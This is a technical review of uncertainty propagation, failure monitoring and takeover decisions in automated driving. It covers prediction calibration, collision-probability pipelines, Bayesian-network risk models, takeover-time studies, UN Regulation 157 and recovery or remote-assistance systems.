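| Constant speed and direction | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.69 s |

HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is clear at 8 seconds but could be due to chance at 3 seconds, given the standard errors of about 0.05. Its lead over the constant-speed predictor could be due to chance at both.

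nuPlan contains no class probabilities. HAICU could use them only during training, on a different data set, so its advantage in the driving test must have another source. Shah and colleagues attribute it to better-calibrated predictions. HAICU predicted positions less accurately than Trajectron++ at 8 seconds (the best of five predicted paths had an average error of 5.70 metres, against 4.71), but it gave a higher probability to the paths that vehicles took. But its calibration error was no better than that of Trajectron++ (0.13 for both at 8 seconds, and 0.19 against 0.17 at 3 seconds). The study is good evidence that this kind of planner depends on the whole predicted distribution, but weak evidence that passing on class uncertainty helps.

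Shah and colleagues also multiplied the predicted covariances, which set the size of the ellipses, by factors from one quarter to five. With HAICU, dividing them by three raised the score from 0.73 to 0.77, a change within the margin of error, while multiplying them by five lowered it to 0.64. Smaller ellipses let the car make more progress but reduced its time to collision. With Trajectron++, no factor raised the score above 0.58. If a predictor misses a possible turn, its ellipses are in the wrong place, and resizing them doesn't help much.

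### A pipeline with guarantees

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, pass three kinds of uncertainty to the planner: what another driver intends to do, where that driver's vehicle will be, and where the car itself is.

At a junction, the software runs one tracking filter for each possible manoeuvre: straight on, left or right. The better a manoeuvre explains the vehicle's latest movements, the higher its probability. A forecaster then predicts the vehicle's position over time for each manoeuvre, with an uncertainty that can grow. For the closest approach, the software calculates

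*P*(collision) = 1 − Φ(*d*/*σ*).

Here *d* is the expected gap between the vehicles, *σ* is the standard deviation of the error in that gap, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variances of the two position errors add up:

*σ*² = *σ*(other vehicle)² + *σ*(own car)².

Suppose the gap is 1 metre, and the standard deviation is 0.4 metres for the forecast and 0.3 metres for the car's own position. The combined standard deviation is 0.5 metres, which gives a collision probability of 2.3%. If the software ignored the error in the car's own position, it would calculate 0.6%. With a threshold of 1%, the car would give way in the first case but not in the second.

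When the probability exceeds the threshold, the software blocks the part of the lane that the other vehicle would pass through. The planner may use only the remaining rectangle. Any straight line between two points in a rectangle stays inside it, so the planner always has a path to a goal there. A final filter changes the car's acceleration if the car would otherwise leave the rectangle.

In 100 simulated encounters between two vehicles at a junction, the car never crashed. A planner that treated its forecasts as exact crashed in 36% of the runs, and one that put collision probabilities directly into its path search crashed in 10%. As uncertainty grew, this last planner needed more clearance than the lane offered, so it found no valid path in 14.2% of its planning cycles and repeated its last valid command.

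Zero crashes in 100 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%. The caution also made successful crossings slower, at 11.9 seconds on average compared with 7.7 for the planner that ignored uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues then disabled one part at a time. The car crashed in 29% of runs when they replaced the estimated intention with a random one, in 9% when they used a straight-line forecast, and in 5% when they removed the position uncertainty. The 29% figure is weak evidence for the value of passing on uncertainty, because the random intention was wrong two thirds of the time and the software treated it as certain. Removing the position uncertainty is a cleaner test of that value.

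The guarantee of a valid path is stronger than the guarantee against collisions. The collision formula assumes that position errors follow a normal distribution and that the list of manoeuvres is complete. It also compares the other vehicle's future positions with the car's current one. In a test with small robots, one robot zigzagged, matching no manoeuvre on the list. The estimated intentions kept changing, which kept the risk estimate high, and the other robot waited until it could cross safely. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single trial, and the method does not guarantee a cautious reaction to an unknown manoeuvre.

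A more serious weakness is that the software acts only on the most likely intention. Xu and colleagues argue that a weighted average can underestimate the risk of an unlikely but dangerous manoeuvre, and that the position uncertainty grows when several intentions are almost equally likely. But in the van example, the same rule would use only the 70% chance of a pedestrian, calculate a risk of 0.5% and let the car continue at 40 km/h, even though the 30% chance of a cyclist had also been passed to the decision step.

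### Which doubts are worth passing on

Passing every possibility from one module to the next can take too much computation. If the prediction module samples 20 versions of the scene and the planner samples 20 futures for each, the car must evaluate 400 futures every cycle. McAllister and colleagues saw this as a serious obstacle to using samples in real time.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, try to reduce the work by first checking whether an uncertainty affects the plan. Their system runs several plausible versions of the scene through the planner and estimates how much the plan would improve if the true version were known. It queries a slower but more capable model in the cloud only if the expected improvement is large enough.

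In the van example, knowing the label would be useful, because the car could keep its speed for a pedestrian but should slow for a cyclist. If the person were walking away from the road, the same 70/30 doubt would not change what the car should do. In simulation, the method halved unnecessary cloud requests compared with a fixed schedule and raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%.

### Connecting modules and weather in a graph

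Changing every module to accept distributions is a lot of work, and some causes of failure, such as rain, affect several modules at once. A graph can represent these connections without changing the modules. Engineers often start with a fault tree, which breaks a hazard down into the events that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. For example, a parking car hits a pedestrian if a pedestrian is present AND either the detector misses the pedestrian OR the car brakes too late.

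*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) turns such a tree into a Bayesian network for automated valet parking. Each event becomes a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of the event's probability for every combination of its causes. For a strict OR gate, the table contains 1 wherever at least one cause occurs, but an engineer can enter smaller values if a cause doesn't always lead to the effect.

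The network also has nodes for conditions such as weather, light, road surface and speed. While the car is moving, the software enters the conditions it observes and calculates the probability of any other node:

*P*(event | observations) = *P*(event and observations) / *P*(observations).

In the parking study, rain affects detection and a wet road affects braking, so a single shower can raise the risk of failure in both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pedestrian is present and that it rains 10% of the time.

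| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detector misses the pedestrian | 2% | 8% |
| Car brakes too late | 1% | 5% |
| At least one of the two | 3.0% | 12.6% |

The last row assumes that the two failures are independent once the weather is known. Without a weather report, the risk is the weighted average of the two columns, or about 3.9%. When the rain sensor reports rain, the risk rises to 12.6%.

The network can also reason from effects back to causes. Suppose the rain sensor is broken and the lidar reveals that the camera-based detector has just missed a pedestrian. Misses are more common in rain, so the probability of rain increases from 10% to

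(0.1 × 0.08) / (0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 31%.

The probability of late braking then rises from 1.4% to 2.2%, although the brakes have not yet malfunctioned. A formula that treats the modules as independent would keep it at 1.4%.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran their network in the CARLA driving simulator with changing weather. The runs showed that the software can update its confidence during a drive, but they gave no figures on how well that confidence matched actual failures.

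### From threats to a crash rate

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a framework from Vanderbilt University, has been tested more thoroughly. It uses bow-tie diagrams, which have threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right. Barriers between them can stop a threat from becoming a crash.

For their simulated car, the threats are pedestrians and vehicles in its way. The first barrier is the main driving software, which should slow the car. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and the second barrier is emergency braking based on radar. With one kind of threat, the crash rate is

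*R*(crash) = *R*(threat) × *P*(main software fails) × *P*(emergency braking fails).

Each probability depends on the current conditions. The main software is more likely to fail when its cameras are blurred or covered, or when the images are unlike its training data. Rain adds noise to the radar, which makes emergency braking more likely to fail. If the car meets one obstacle a minute and each barrier fails 10% of the time, it has 0.01 crashes a minute. If a shower also blurs the camera and the failure probabilities rise to 20% and 30%, the crash rate rises sixfold to 0.06, even though neither barrier is more than three times as likely to fail.

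To estimate the real probabilities, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenes with only one kind of threat. For conditions that are either present or absent, they estimated a barrier's failure probability as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of failures in *n* scenes. Nine failures in 48 scenes with a blurred camera would give 10/50, or 20%. A follow-up, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), stores such values in lookup tables for use during a drive.

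They then compared the estimated crash rates with the outcomes of 608 simulated runs. The changing estimates fitted the outcomes clearly better than a constant rate, even though the constant had been chosen with hindsight to match the average. Above one crash per minute, ReSonAte tended to overestimate the risk.

The average was 0.83 crashes per minute, so these results are weak evidence about a car that crashes once in many thousands of hours. Hartsell and colleagues note that random simulations would rarely produce the failures of a more mature system. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increased the time per cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 40 km/h, the car travels more than two metres during the longer cycle.

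### Where the chain breaks

Perception passes on almost no uncertainty when it is confidently wrong, and none when it misses an object. If it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99% and the person is a cyclist, the next module has little reason to prepare for a cyclist. HAICU's developers examined a public driving data set from Lyft, the only one with class probabilities at the time, and found the probabilities too overconfident for research on perception uncertainty.

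A module monitor could be used to correct the information the planner receives, as well as to trigger an alarm. Suppose a monitor has learned that the detector's "pedestrian" labels are wrong 30% of the time in images like the current one, usually because the person is a cyclist. The software could then give the planner a 70/30 split between pedestrian and cyclist instead of the detector's own 99/1. For a missed object, it could give the planner the alternative scenes that Antonante and colleagues use to estimate risk. None of the driving experiments described here tested using monitors this way.

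The receiving module must also respond properly to the uncertainty. In the openpilot crash that Norden and colleagues simulated, the perception module output high uncertainty, but the planner did not account for it enough.

Graphs depend just as heavily on the probabilities assigned to them. In the parking study, experts set the initial probabilities, which engineers can later refine with simulations or recorded drives. ReSonAte's main barrier depends on six yes-or-no conditions and one continuous measurement. The six conditions alone have 64 combinations, so 300 scenes provide fewer than five per combination on average. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each condition separately and combined the results by assuming independence. As a result, the model can't capture, for example, that a blurred left camera is much more dangerous when the right one is covered.

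ReSonAte also assumes that the barriers share no causes of failure beyond the conditions in the model. If an engineer left out a power fault that disables both the main software and the radar, the calculated crash rate would be far too low.

End-to-end systems may have no point where one module can pass its uncertainty to another. McAllister and colleagues suggest training the whole network together but having it output intermediate results, such as depth and labelled image regions, each with its uncertainty. *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes an end-to-end model that uses uncertainty about its surroundings to plan its path, so propagation is possible within a single network. But engineers have to build in the intermediate outputs from the start, and a company that buys a finished network may receive only the planned path.

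## When should the car ask a human to take over?

Kuhn's framework triggers a takeover when the predicted probability of failure reaches a single threshold. But a 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian in seven seconds calls for a different response from a 5% chance of hitting her in two seconds, because a human can do much more in seven.

### Weighing the risk against the takeover

Let *p* be the probability that the car will fail if it carries on, and *L* the harm the failure would cause. If the car asks for help, the human has a chance *q* of averting the failure in the time left. The takeover itself also causes some harm, *c*, whether or not a failure was coming. This harm includes the interruption and the risk that a startled driver causes a crash.

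If the car carries on, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + *c*. Asking is better when the second number is smaller, which simplifies to

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*q* × *L*).

The threshold therefore depends on *q*, which depends on the time left. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop. It would otherwise cover that distance in 1.1 seconds, so the driver must start braking at least that long before the car would reach the pedestrian. This example assumes that a crash is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, and the shares of drivers who respond in time are also invented.

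| Time left | Latest useful response | Drivers who manage it (*q*) | Ask if *p* exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 seconds | 5.9 s after the request | 90% | 1.1% |
| 2 seconds | 0.9 s after the request | 5% | 20% |

If the failure probability is 5%, the car should ask a human to take over when it has seven seconds left, but brake by itself when it has only two.

No fixed threshold works for both rows. With a threshold of 10%, the car would not request a takeover for a 5% risk that the driver could still avert, but would request one for a 15% risk that the driver almost certainly couldn't. The other two quantities also vary. If the likely crash is only 20 times as bad as a takeover, both thresholds rise fivefold, and at two seconds no probability is high enough to justify a request. A hurried takeover may also be riskier than a calm one, so *c* may rise as *q* falls.

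The rule needs a calibrated probability, which few of the monitors provide. Somebody also has to decide how many unnecessary takeovers are as bad as one injured pedestrian, which no experiment can settle.

### Seventeen false alarms for every real one

Kuhn's combined monitor has 86% recall and a 15% false positive rate, so if failures follow 1% of samples, only about 5.5% of its warnings are real. If failures follow only 0.1% of samples, that share falls to 0.6%. For half the warnings to be real at the 1% rate, the false positive rate would have to drop below 0.9% with no loss of recall.

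Under the takeover rule, the car should still ask. With seven seconds left, a probability of 5.5% is well above the threshold of 1.1%. Eighteen requests are as bad as 18 takeovers, but on average they avert 0.9 crashes, each 100 times as bad as a takeover.

But this assumes that the driver responds to the eighteenth request as well as to the first. If drivers learn from false alarms to ignore requests, *q* falls, and once it is below about 18%, the requests do more harm than good. An engineer who tunes the threshold one decision at a time would miss this effect, because part of the harm from a false alarm comes at later requests.

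There is little direct evidence on how quickly drivers stop responding to takeover requests after false alarms. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites a warning by Huang and Pitts that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. This suggests that even a correct request can look false if the driver can't yet see the problem, but an engineer can't use it to estimate how much *q* drops after ten false alarms.

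### Waiting for more warnings

One remedy is to ask only after several consecutive warnings. If successive outputs were independent, requiring two warnings in a row would reduce the false positive rate from 15% to 2.3% and recall from 86% to 74%. About 25% of the alarms would then be real. With three in a row, 66% would be real, but recall would fall to 64%.

The outputs of Kuhn's monitor are far from independent. Each motion sample covers three seconds, and the monitor then averages 30 outputs, so every smoothed value draws on almost six seconds of driving. Waiting for three consecutive values instead of one takes only 0.2 seconds longer, but it adds almost no new information. Two values with no data in common would be about six seconds apart, so waiting for both would use up most of the seven-second lead.

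The car also travels farther during a longer wait. At ten outputs a second, the tenth consecutive warning comes 0.9 seconds after the first, and a car at 40 km/h travels another 10 metres in that time. Some real warnings never last that long. The monitor by Cheng and colleagues caught fewer than half as many motorway crashes when it needed ten warnings in a row instead of one. In a simulated drive described in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a monitor could slow the car only after three consecutive uncertain updates. The warning didn't last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

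Waiting is still worthwhile if the next second brings enough new information. Suppose the failure probability is 5% with seven seconds left. Asking immediately prevents the expected harm of 4.5 takeovers and causes the harm of one, for a net gain of 3.5. Now suppose that waiting one second would let the monitor predict with certainty whether the failure was coming, but would lower *q* from 90% to 85%. The car would then ask in only 5% of cases, and the expected gain would be 0.05 × (85 − 1) = 4.2. No real monitor can reach certainty in a second, so an engineer would have to measure how quickly its predictions improve as the failure approaches.

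### How long drivers need

Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. One meta-analysis in their review covers 520 takeover cases, with mean times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaging 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Drivers who are already watching the road probably respond faster, so the 1.14-second average is a poor estimate for a passenger who is reading.

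How long a driver takes to take over depends on the traffic and what the driver is doing. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. In another, young drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds, and older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds.

Takeover times have a long right tail, so the mean doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. An engineer needs to know what share of drivers respond within the time available. Drivers also take longer to respond when they have more time. In one study, the mean takeover time rose from 2.10 seconds when drivers had five seconds to 2.89 seconds when they had seven.

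The time budget has to extend beyond the driver's first input, which only starts the takeover. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. The average recommended budget is almost nine seconds, made up of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds and six seconds after it. Experiments often use seven seconds, but some of the researchers found that this left drivers with a poor understanding of the traffic around them. Kuhn's seven-second warning is therefore near the lower end of what an inattentive driver needs, and any delay for confirming the alarm would shorten it.

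A fixed time budget has the same problem as a fixed threshold. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting each driver's takeover time, for example from hand position and gaze, and adding a buffer. They conclude that more time helps only up to a point, after which drivers may become less alert or doubt that the request is real. In the takeover rule, the car would use the same prediction to estimate *q* for the current driver.

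### The seconds after the handover

Even when a driver takes over promptly, the danger doesn't end at once. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. They studied time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing it.

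In 2,031 cases, the car was still approaching the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

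The reason is partly geometric. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *v*, the time to collision starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

*v*² / *s*.

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the car needs to brake at a gentle 1.25 m/s². Doubling the closing speed quadruples the braking needed, so at 10 m/s the car has to brake hard, at 5 m/s².

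These drivers chose to take over, often because the gap was already shrinking, so the recordings don't show that handovers cause danger. But they show that estimates of *q* based only on reaction time are too high. The calculation for the pedestrian assumed full braking from the driver's first input. If the braking took another second to build up, a request with two seconds left would always come too late.

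### When the car gives no warning

Some of the recordings also suggest that the car had lost track of the vehicle it was approaching. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases in which a car rapidly closed on the vehicle ahead, and in 97 of them the logged data on that vehicle was missing, late or inconsistent with the video. The recordings don't show which part of the car was responsible. If a car's failure estimate depends on the same faulty data, *p* stays low and no takeover rule will trigger a request, which researchers call a silent failure.

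*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a display could help drivers notice such failures. In a driving simulator, 48 people supervised a Level 2 car that failed six times without warning. In one scene, a pedestrian came out from behind a parked vehicle. One group had no extra display. The others saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a line showing its planned path, or both, projected onto the view of the road. The only sign of trouble was a missing box around the pedestrian or a planned path that ran through her.

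Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%. Compared with no display, the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.61 points (the average rating was 5.2), while showing the planned path instead of the boxes raised trust by 15.5 points (the average across all groups was 45.7). The combined display raised trust even more, but gave drivers less situation awareness than the boxes alone.

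More trust may not be a benefit when the car is about to hit somebody. None of the displays had a clear direct effect on whether drivers took over. A statistical model linked all three to more takeovers through better situation awareness, but this is weak evidence because only 12 drivers used each display. The simulator also skipped ahead as soon as a driver braked or steered, so the experiment couldn't show whether the driver would have avoided the crash.

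Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds later for hidden hazards than for visible ones, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. A display of detected objects can show the driver that the car has missed a visible pedestrian, but it can't help while a van hides her from the driver too. The display also helps only if the driver is watching the road, which a Level 3 car doesn't require.

### What the rules require

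United Nations Regulation No. 157 sets times for the handover to the driver in automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, or a failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. It must escalate the request within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may not begin until ten seconds after the request, unless a severe failure justifies starting at once. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre.

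At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds and needs another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The regulation therefore relies on the car being able to drive safely for about 19 seconds after it asks the human to take over. Kuhn's monitor warns of failures at most seven seconds away, so if a warning is right, the failure will come before the car may normally begin to stop.

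The regulation lets the car slow down while it waits for the driver, and requires it to brake or swerve immediately if a collision is imminent. Its definition of a severe failure mentions essential components such as an electronic control unit, so it's unclear whether a high score from a monitor would qualify. The handover provisions also set no failure probability at which the car must ask the driver to take over, but the manufacturer must declare the types of situation that trigger a request.

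The UN vehicle forum adopted a new regulation on fully automated driving in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July says it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case for their system and run a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Neither announcement mentions a counterpart to the ten-second wait.

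### Slowing, stopping or calling

A takeover is only one of the car's options, and the same calculation can compare them all. The car should choose the response with the lowest expected loss, *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + *c*, where *p* is the probability of failure if the car does nothing, *L* is the loss if the failure happens, and *q* and *c* are each response's chance of averting the failure and the loss it causes itself. The table continues the invented example with seven seconds left. A takeover counts as a loss of 1 and a crash as a loss of 100.

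| Response | Cost | Failures averted | Loss if *p* = 0.5% | Loss if *p* = 5% | Loss if *p* = 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Slow down | 0.1 | 60% | **0.3** | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| Ask the driver | 1 | 90% | 1.05 | **1.5** | 6.0 |
| Stop safely | 3 | 95% | 3.03 | 3.25 | **5.5** |

A car with these numbers would slow down at a low probability, call the driver at a moderate one and stop at a high one. It could also combine responses. Slowing down while calling the driver is especially useful, because halving the car's speed roughly doubles the time the driver has to respond. Slowing down unnecessarily does little harm, so this response also suits a monitor with many false alarms, such as one whose warnings are only 5.5% likely to be real.

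Stopping is riskier because a stationary car can be a hazard. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes safely, or its own lane if it can't.

The car could also switch to a cautious backup planner, but it would then have to recover, which it often failed to do in Tsai and Hariri's tests.

### Automatic recovery

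*AutoAgent0* describes a system that tries to solve this problem without retraining the driving network. A separate perception module checks the scene, and fixed rules check each planned path for collisions, lane keeping and progress. If every path fails, a model that can interpret images and text picks one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The rules check the new path, and if they reject it, the model receives the reason and picks again. If no path passes, the car brakes.

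The researchers tested this on simulated routes with unusual obstacles, using an end-to-end network called SparseDriveV2. They added one part at a time.

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---:|---:|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With path checks and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the extra perception module as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

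Checking paths and braking prevented most collisions, but the car often got stuck and so completed slightly fewer routes than before. Adding recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate by more than nine percentage points, but led to almost three times as many collisions as braking alone. About two thirds of the recovery attempts returned the car to normal driving. A company that values safety far more than progress might prefer the version that brakes and waits for help.

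In a separate comparison on 160 routes, cars with simpler monitors completed fewer trips than cars with no monitor. Slowing down whenever the driving network was uncertain reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 46.3%, and braking whenever the car broke a safe-distance rule reduced it to 55.6%. *AutoAgent0* reached 83.8%. Slowing therefore does little harm to the success rate only if the car soon speeds up again.

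A warning must also be able to change what the car does. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the safe-distance monitor sent a braking request, but the software kept the original path because it scored higher. The car braked later and still hit something.

The main obstacle to using *AutoAgent0* on a road is its slow response. The model took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer a recovery request, and the simulator was paused while it did. A real car at 40 km/h would have travelled 52 metres in that time. The model could plausibly help a car that has already stopped behind an obstacle, but the results don't show that it could prevent a crash in moving traffic. That would still require fast, independent emergency braking.

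### Remote help arrives late

A remote operator can also help a car that is stuck, but the answer takes time to arrive. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines decision latency, *τ*, as the time from when the car asks a question to when it carries out the answer. This includes the operator's thinking time and the network delay in both directions.

An answer can be right when the operator gives it and wrong when the car acts on it. Suppose the car asks whether it can turn before a pedestrian reaches the crossing. If the answer takes three seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved more than four metres, about the width of a lane. Xie and colleagues therefore count a decision as safe only if

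*P*(no collision at time *t* + *τ*) > 1 − *λ*,

where *t* is the time of the question and *λ* is the highest acceptable collision risk.

The system predicts where nearby road users could be after the delay and shades the risky areas on the operator's screen. These areas grow with the delay. The car also checks the operator's answer and rejects it if it is out of date or physically impossible. In simulation, the system reduced collisions by a factor of up to 8.98 compared with one that ignored the delay. The delays were simulated, and the risk calculation considers only the nearest moving obstacle, so the benefit on a busy street could be much smaller.

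### When nobody is at the wheel

Robotaxi passengers are not required to drive, so the chance *q* that a person inside the car averts the failure is effectively zero. *p* × *q* × *L* therefore never exceeds *c*, and a takeover request makes no sense. The car can still slow down, switch to a backup planner, recover automatically or stop safely, and it needs at least one of these to work without any human. Remote help can come afterwards. According to Xie and colleagues, for example, Waymo's cars stop when they are uncertain and then ask a remote operator for guidance.

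A whole-car monitor could still be useful in such a fleet, because a warning seven seconds ahead would let the operator start looking at the scene before the car stops. But a small team, rather than individual drivers, would have to handle the false alarms. With a false positive rate of 15%, about 15 cars in a fleet of 100 would be raising a false alarm at any moment. Each car could instead slow down on its own at the first warning and call an operator only if it stops or the probability stays high.

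## Why is a combined framework still an open problem?

At the end of his dissertation, Kuhn suggests combining all his monitors and testing them together in a real vehicle. Several research groups have since built parts of such a system, but as of December 2026, no one appears to have published a framework that combines calibrated module failure probabilities into a takeover decision and has been tested in a vehicle. A central part of this task is deriving the accuracy of a whole system from the accuracy of its probabilistic modules, which *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists as unsolved.

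### What exists so far

The most complete attempt in a real vehicle was made on automated shuttle buses that carry passengers in public traffic. Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems*, added small diagnostic programs to every stage of the buses' software. Each program outputs a state such as "OK", "warning" or "error". A single error puts a whole group, such as sensors or localisation, in the error state. The bus then slows down, and a display shows the fault to the safety driver.

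The framework also uses a graph of which parts depend on which. When the researchers interrupted a sensor, localisation and perception raised errors too. With the graph, only the sensor group showed a lasting error, although localisation briefly showed one first because its check reacted faster.

This is close to the rule in Kuhn's diagram, but the states contain no probabilities, so a 10% risk and a 60% risk could produce the same state. Also, three of the five checks in the test covered only whether messages arrived on time. These checks will pass even if the detector misses the pedestrian behind the delivery van, as long as it sends its list of objects on time.

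*Connected Dependability Cage* describes two perception monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3. One compares camera and lidar detections in the area the car is about to enter. In a car park, the researchers attached a poster of a car to a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network did not classify it, and the car made an emergency stop. The other monitor checks for unfamiliar objects and behaviour, and it stopped the car for a person lying on the ground. The researchers tested each monitor separately and reported no error rates.

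In *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*, Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) use a Bayesian network to combine the condition of a vehicle's components into scores for what the vehicle can still do. When one of four motors failed, the acceleration score fell from 90% to about 63%. When two failed, it fell to about 37%, while the braking score stayed at 90% or higher. They suggest ruling out any manoeuvre that scores below 50%, so a car with two failed motors could stop but not carry on at normal speed. The scores come from rules written by experts, so they are not measured probabilities.

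In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide driving into situations, such as a rainy night with little wind, and estimate how often one component fails in each. The strength of this method is that its probabilities are measured. They applied it to an object detector but left combining several components to future work. The estimate is also the same for every image from a given situation, so it can't show that the detector has just lost a particular pedestrian.

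| Attempt | Module failure probabilities | Combination | Response | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orf and colleagues | None, only states | Any error counts, with a dependency graph | Slow down and inform the driver | Real buses, deliberate faults |
| *Connected Dependability Cage* | None, only alarms | Not tested | Emergency stop | Real car in a car park |
| Schubert and colleagues | Expert scores | Bayesian network | Rule out manoeuvres | Recorded drives with artificial faults |
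| Herd and colleagues | Estimated for each situation | Not tested | None | One detector, no vehicle |
| Cheng and colleagues | None, one crash score | Learned from crashes | Warning | Simulator |

### Few recordings show both the error and the outcome

Failure recordings become harder to collect as driving software improves. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 km per disengagement for automated cars in the US. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 123 million km to record as many disengagements as Kuhn used. His BMW prototypes disengaged far more often, but their recordings are private.

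Public data on driver assistance have grown. Researchers can request access to all 16,446 takeover clips collected by Wang and Zhou, each covering the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. But many of these takeovers are unrelated to failures. After removing turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206. Even this sorting is uncertain, because when the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, only 79.4% of the labels matched.

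*BATON* (2026) is a benchmark with up to 108,534 samples for predicting whether a driver will take over within one, three or five seconds. Its developers warn that the driver's own braking or steering can appear in the data before the assistance switches off. In Wang and Zhou's clips, this happened in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. A monitor that can detect a foot on the brake may therefore score well by recognising a takeover that has already begun. To avoid this, evaluators should measure lead time to the driver's first action.

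Neither collection has a full set of labels for module errors. Wang and Zhou's clips include logged outputs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, but someone has to check these against the video to find errors.

Simulation is currently the most practical source of joint labels. The simulated drives of Cheng and colleagues include Apollo's module outputs, the true positions of all vehicles and any crashes. An engineer could calculate the detector's errors by comparing its output with the true positions, then check whether a crash followed. If several modules behaved abnormally, the engineer could use the fault-finding tool by Zheng and colleagues to identify the one most likely responsible, although the tool's tests included no perception faults. The engineer would still need some labelled road recordings to check whether the simulated errors resemble real ones.

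### A takeover hides what would have happened

Suppose a monitor raises the alarm as the car approaches the delivery van, and the safety driver brakes. The pedestrian crosses safely. The warning was correct if the car had failed to detect her, but the takeover was unnecessary if the car was about to brake anyway. A recording of the street may look the same in both cases, and a monitor trained on it will learn the same label.

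Running the monitor silently during test drives removes some of this uncertainty, because its warnings can't influence the driver. When it logs an alarm and nobody intervenes, the recording shows whether the car handled the situation. What the car would have done on its own remains unknown only when the driver takes over.

Zhou and colleagues tried to filter out takeovers that had no cause in the driving software. They examined disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou, looking for road users whose behaviour was rare in the driving policy's training data. If they found none, they classified the takeover as casual. To test the method, they treated 2,400 moments of ordinary driving as casual takeovers, and it classified 92.5% of them correctly. This rose to 99.7% when they considered only road users within 20 metres.

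However, the filter would be risky in a combined framework. In another test, the perception system missed rubbish on the road and a simulated driver stopped the car. The method excluded 94.7% of these cases because it found no unusual behaviour by other road users. Excluding them was correct for Zhou and colleagues' aim of improving the driving policy, but a takeover monitor should learn from such failures.

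A more direct approach is to replay the drive in a simulator, starting from the recorded positions and speeds but leaving the driving software in control. The takeover was probably necessary if the simulated car hits the pedestrian, and probably unnecessary if it brakes in time.

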